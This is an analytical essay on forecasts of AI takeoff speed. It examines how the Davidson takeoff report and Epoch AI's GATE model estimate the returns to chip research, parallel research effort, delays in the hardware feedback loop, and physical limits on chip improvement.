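Takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of human cognitive work to AI that far exceeds human ability. Forecasting it requires an estimate of how fast chips would improve if AI did the research, and several forecasts take their estimate from the same calculation. The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) models companies and governments that "wake up" to the value of advanced AI and expand research and chip production as fast as they can, while AI takes over more and more of the work. Davidson used Bloom and colleagues' data to estimate what the extra chip research would achieve.

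### The origin of 5.2

Davidson took their narrow series of research spending, which includes equipment makers, extended it past 2015 using recent growth rates, and adjusted it for inflation. He then calculated the running total of spending and divided the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of that total.

| Period | Yearly growth of FLOP/$ | Yearly growth of cumulative spending | r |
|---|---|---|---|
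| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022 (GPUs) | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The first three rows use only three values of FLOP/$, for 1970, 2008 and 2018. The last row uses Epoch AI's data on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Davidson chose the value in that row, 5.2, as his central estimate. He describes the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

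The table suggests that r has fallen. If it had stayed at 7.1 after 2008, FLOP/$ would have grown by about 38% a year over the next decade instead of 23%. Slower growth in spending therefore explains only part of the slowdown.

Davidson's r of 5.2 is close to the r for chip density, 1/0.2, partly by coincidence. His output measure grew more slowly, at 28% a year instead of 35%, but so did his input measure, at 5.4% instead of 6.8%. He adjusted spending for prices instead of researchers' pay, which makes research effort appear to grow faster, and he used cumulative spending instead of annual spending. Annual spending grew by only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020, while the cumulative total still reflected the rapid expansion of earlier decades. Using annual spending would have given an r of 28%/4%, or 7. Both estimates use the same spending data, so they don't independently confirm each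 other.

Davidson was also unsure which research to count. His model starts from the roughly $80 billion spent on semiconductor research in 2022. Spending on all computing and electronics research was about $400 billion, and spending on AI chip research alone was much lower. He thinks AI chip research matters more in the short run, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and computing and electronics research as a whole matters more once progress requires a new kind of computing.

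### How quickly extra research pays off

The r in the table describes steady growth, so it is a poor guide to the first years after a sudden expansion. Davidson guesses that after the "wake up", spending on chip research could grow by 17% a year. At r = 5.2, FLOP/$ would then eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But the running total of spending takes time to speed up, and he expects a lag of more than ten years. If spending had previously grown by 4% a year, then after ten years at 17% the total would be growing by about 11% a year and FLOP/$ by about 55%.

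Davidson worries that this is too conservative, because automation could make research jump at the start instead of rising gradually. The effect of such a jump depends heavily on λ, the returns to parallel effort.

Suppose research effort has grown by 5% a year for a long time, and automation then raises it tenfold overnight. For now, this example ignores the additional AI researchers that better chips would run. All past effort adds up to 20 years of work at the pre-automation rate (1 ÷ 0.05). If λ = 1, two years at ten times that rate add another 20 years' worth, which doubles cumulative effort. With r = 5, FLOP/$ therefore doubles five times, a 32-fold rise.

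If λ = 0.4, duplication reduces the tenfold increase in effort to a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Past effort, adjusted the same way, grew by 2% a year, so its total equals 50 years of effort at the current rate. Two years at 2.5 times that rate add the equivalent of 5 more years, which raises the total by 10%. With β = λ/r = 0.08, FLOP/$ rises by a factor of 1.10^(1/0.08), or about 3.3.

Without automation, FLOP/$ would have risen about 1.65-fold in those two years. The difference between 3.3-fold and 32-fold comes entirely from λ, which cannot be estimated from steady historical trends.

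### Borrowing λ from a chess program

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model simulating how AI automation would affect investment and economic growth, uses r = 5.2 from Davidson and λ = 0.4 from Erdil and colleagues' work on Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI chose the Stockfish value for λ because Stockfish had by far the best data. These values give β = 0.4 ÷ 5.2, or about 0.077.

Epoch AI then lowered λ further, multiplying 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14, because the research input in *GATE* is money and doubling a research budget does not double the amount of human research. It left β unchanged, so the returns to research spending in the model are 0.14 ÷ 0.077, or about 1.8, roughly a third of the 5.2 from Davidson that Epoch AI started with. This looks like a double adjustment, since the 5.2 already measures the returns to spending. Keeping the returns at 5.2 with λ = 0.14 would require a β of about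 0.027.

With the default values, a tenfold rise in spending raises the growth of FLOP/$ only from 27.5% a year to about 38%. That increase may be reasonable while talented people are scarce, but it is probably too small for AI researchers, which a company can copy as long as it has the chips to run them. Users of the model can set λ as high as 1, and Epoch AI notes that spending becomes a better measure of research as AI replaces human labour.

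### From all research to AI research

Davidson and colleagues adjust the estimate differently to reach their 65% chance that chip technology alone could sustain accelerating progress. They start from an r of about 5 for all research inputs and assume that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, which lowers r to 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips can train more capable models as well as run more copies of existing ones, and reduce it to about 4 because they expect r to decline. They make a further reduction, of unstated size, because some experts believe that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

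The 60% figure is unsourced, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. If the other steps are right, r stays above 1 as long as thinking makes up more than 15% of research inputs. Without the doubling for better-trained models, the threshold is 30%.

The more important assumption is that the share stays fixed no matter how many AI researchers are added. With a share of 60%, a thousand times as many researchers using the same laboratories would produce 63 times as much effective research (1,000^0.6). That is possible only if extra thinking can keep making up for the lack of extra equipment. Engineers can simulate more and choose their experiments better, but they still have to process real silicon to find out whether a new manufacturing step works.

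Davidson's 2023 model is more cautious about the wider economy, where unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay fixed. If chip research had a similar limit, AI researchers could raise the rate of progress at most fourfold at λ = 1, and further gains would require more laboratories and equipment. An r of 4 would then overstate what AI could achieve without them.

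Automating the thinking in chip research may take longer than in software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) points out that chip researchers often pass on specialized knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data for training AI. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and physical experiments make it harder to check automatically whether the work is good.

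By late 2026, AI agents could write and repair the code that describes a circuit, run verification tools and carry a design through several stages. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) reports that Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, has announced speed-ups of up to 50-fold in producing validated circuit code for selected tasks. This is a vendor's figure for one part of the process. If that part took 20% of a project, a 50-fold speed-up would shorten the project by just under 20%. Wang finds no comparable public measure of how quickly teams get design changes accepted, and cites a 2024 industry survey in which the first manufactured chips worked in only 14% of projects. Designing circuits is also separate from developing new manufacturing processes, which accounts for much of the historical growth in transistor density.

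### Combining chips with software

Chip research can combine with software research to accelerate growth. The amount of AI labour depends on both the available computing power and how efficiently software uses it, so AI labour grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of FLOP/$ and software efficiency. If AI does all the research in both fields, each technology grows at its own r times the growth rate of AI labour. Growth then accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. Davidson and colleagues use this rule and put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and 75% for software and chip technology together.

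A high r for chips matters even if AI does little of the chip research. Suppose doubling AI labour raises chip research effort by only 5% of a doubling. At r = 5, chips still contribute 0.25 to the sum. A software r of 0.8, too low by itself, would then be enough for acceleration.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop this idea into a model of several research sectors that raise one another's productivity. They add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads growth to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks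 if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

Chips may matter less if software progress can accelerate by itself. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But they warn that software probably couldn't sustain an intelligence explosion alone if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest AI models grow. Software progress would then depend on more or better chips.

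### The time round the loop

Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but need about a year to make as many chips as already exist, judging by how quickly NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled. Improvements to ASML's machines take longer, because the company has to build the machines and chipmakers have to install them. A new factory takes years. In a sample of 635 factory projects that Epoch AI cites, going from construction to production took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

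Chan and colleagues focus on software partly because hardware improvements typically depend on years-long manufacturing and construction cycles. Davidson and colleagues expect shorter delays, since AI would automate the fastest steps first and then help shorten the others.

Ord calls the time round the loop the generation time, and shows how fast it must shrink towards zero for growth to reach infinity at a fixed date. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last.

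If each chip generation takes some minimum time, FLOP/$ can't become infinite in finite time, but it can still accelerate rapidly. Suppose that in the earlier example, with r = 5, λ = 1 and effort that has grown by 5% a year, AI takes over all the research at its current scale, without the tenfold jump, and the workforce then grows in proportion to FLOP/$. Without a delay, FLOP/$ becomes infinite after five years. If each year's AI researchers have to run on chips designed by the end of the previous year, FLOP/$ rises 2.5-fold in three years, 8-fold in five and about 400-fold in seven. A fixed one-year delay postpones the surge by two or three years.

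A lower λ can slow the process more than this. At λ = 0.4, the version without a delay takes 12.5 years to reach infinity instead of five. The example still overstates the speed of the feedback loop, because it assumes every AI researcher moves to the latest chips each year. But better designs improve only newly made chips, so the average chip in use lags behind the best one.

### Room left before physical limits

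The 400-fold improvement in the example might exceed what current chip technology allows. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current technology could improve about 100-fold more. They estimate a total improvement of about a millionfold if future chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary, irreversible computing. A millionfold improvement is about 20 doublings, nearly as many as chip density went through between 1971 and 2014.

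Epoch AI is more optimistic about current technology. The default in *GATE* allows a 100,000-fold rise in FLOP/$, with a range from a thousandfold to ten-millionfold. Epoch AI assumes that electricity becomes ten times cheaper, so part of this rise comes from outside chip research. The calculation also uses an energy limit for low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI's limit for more precise 16-bit arithmetic is about 16 times lower.

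Growth would slow well before chips reached the ceiling. Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate by the share of the total available improvement that remains, measured in factors of ten. If five factors of ten are available, the growth rate is halved after two and a half of them, a roughly 300-fold improvement. Davidson's model instead reduces r towards zero as FLOP/$ approaches its limit, though he adds that a new kind of computing could bring faster progress.

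The limit on chip improvement therefore largely determines how long acceleration could last. Suppose r starts at 4 and falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the limit. If chips can improve 100-fold, r drops below 1 after a roughly 30-fold improvement. If they can improve a millionfold, r stays above 1 until chips are about 30,000 times better.
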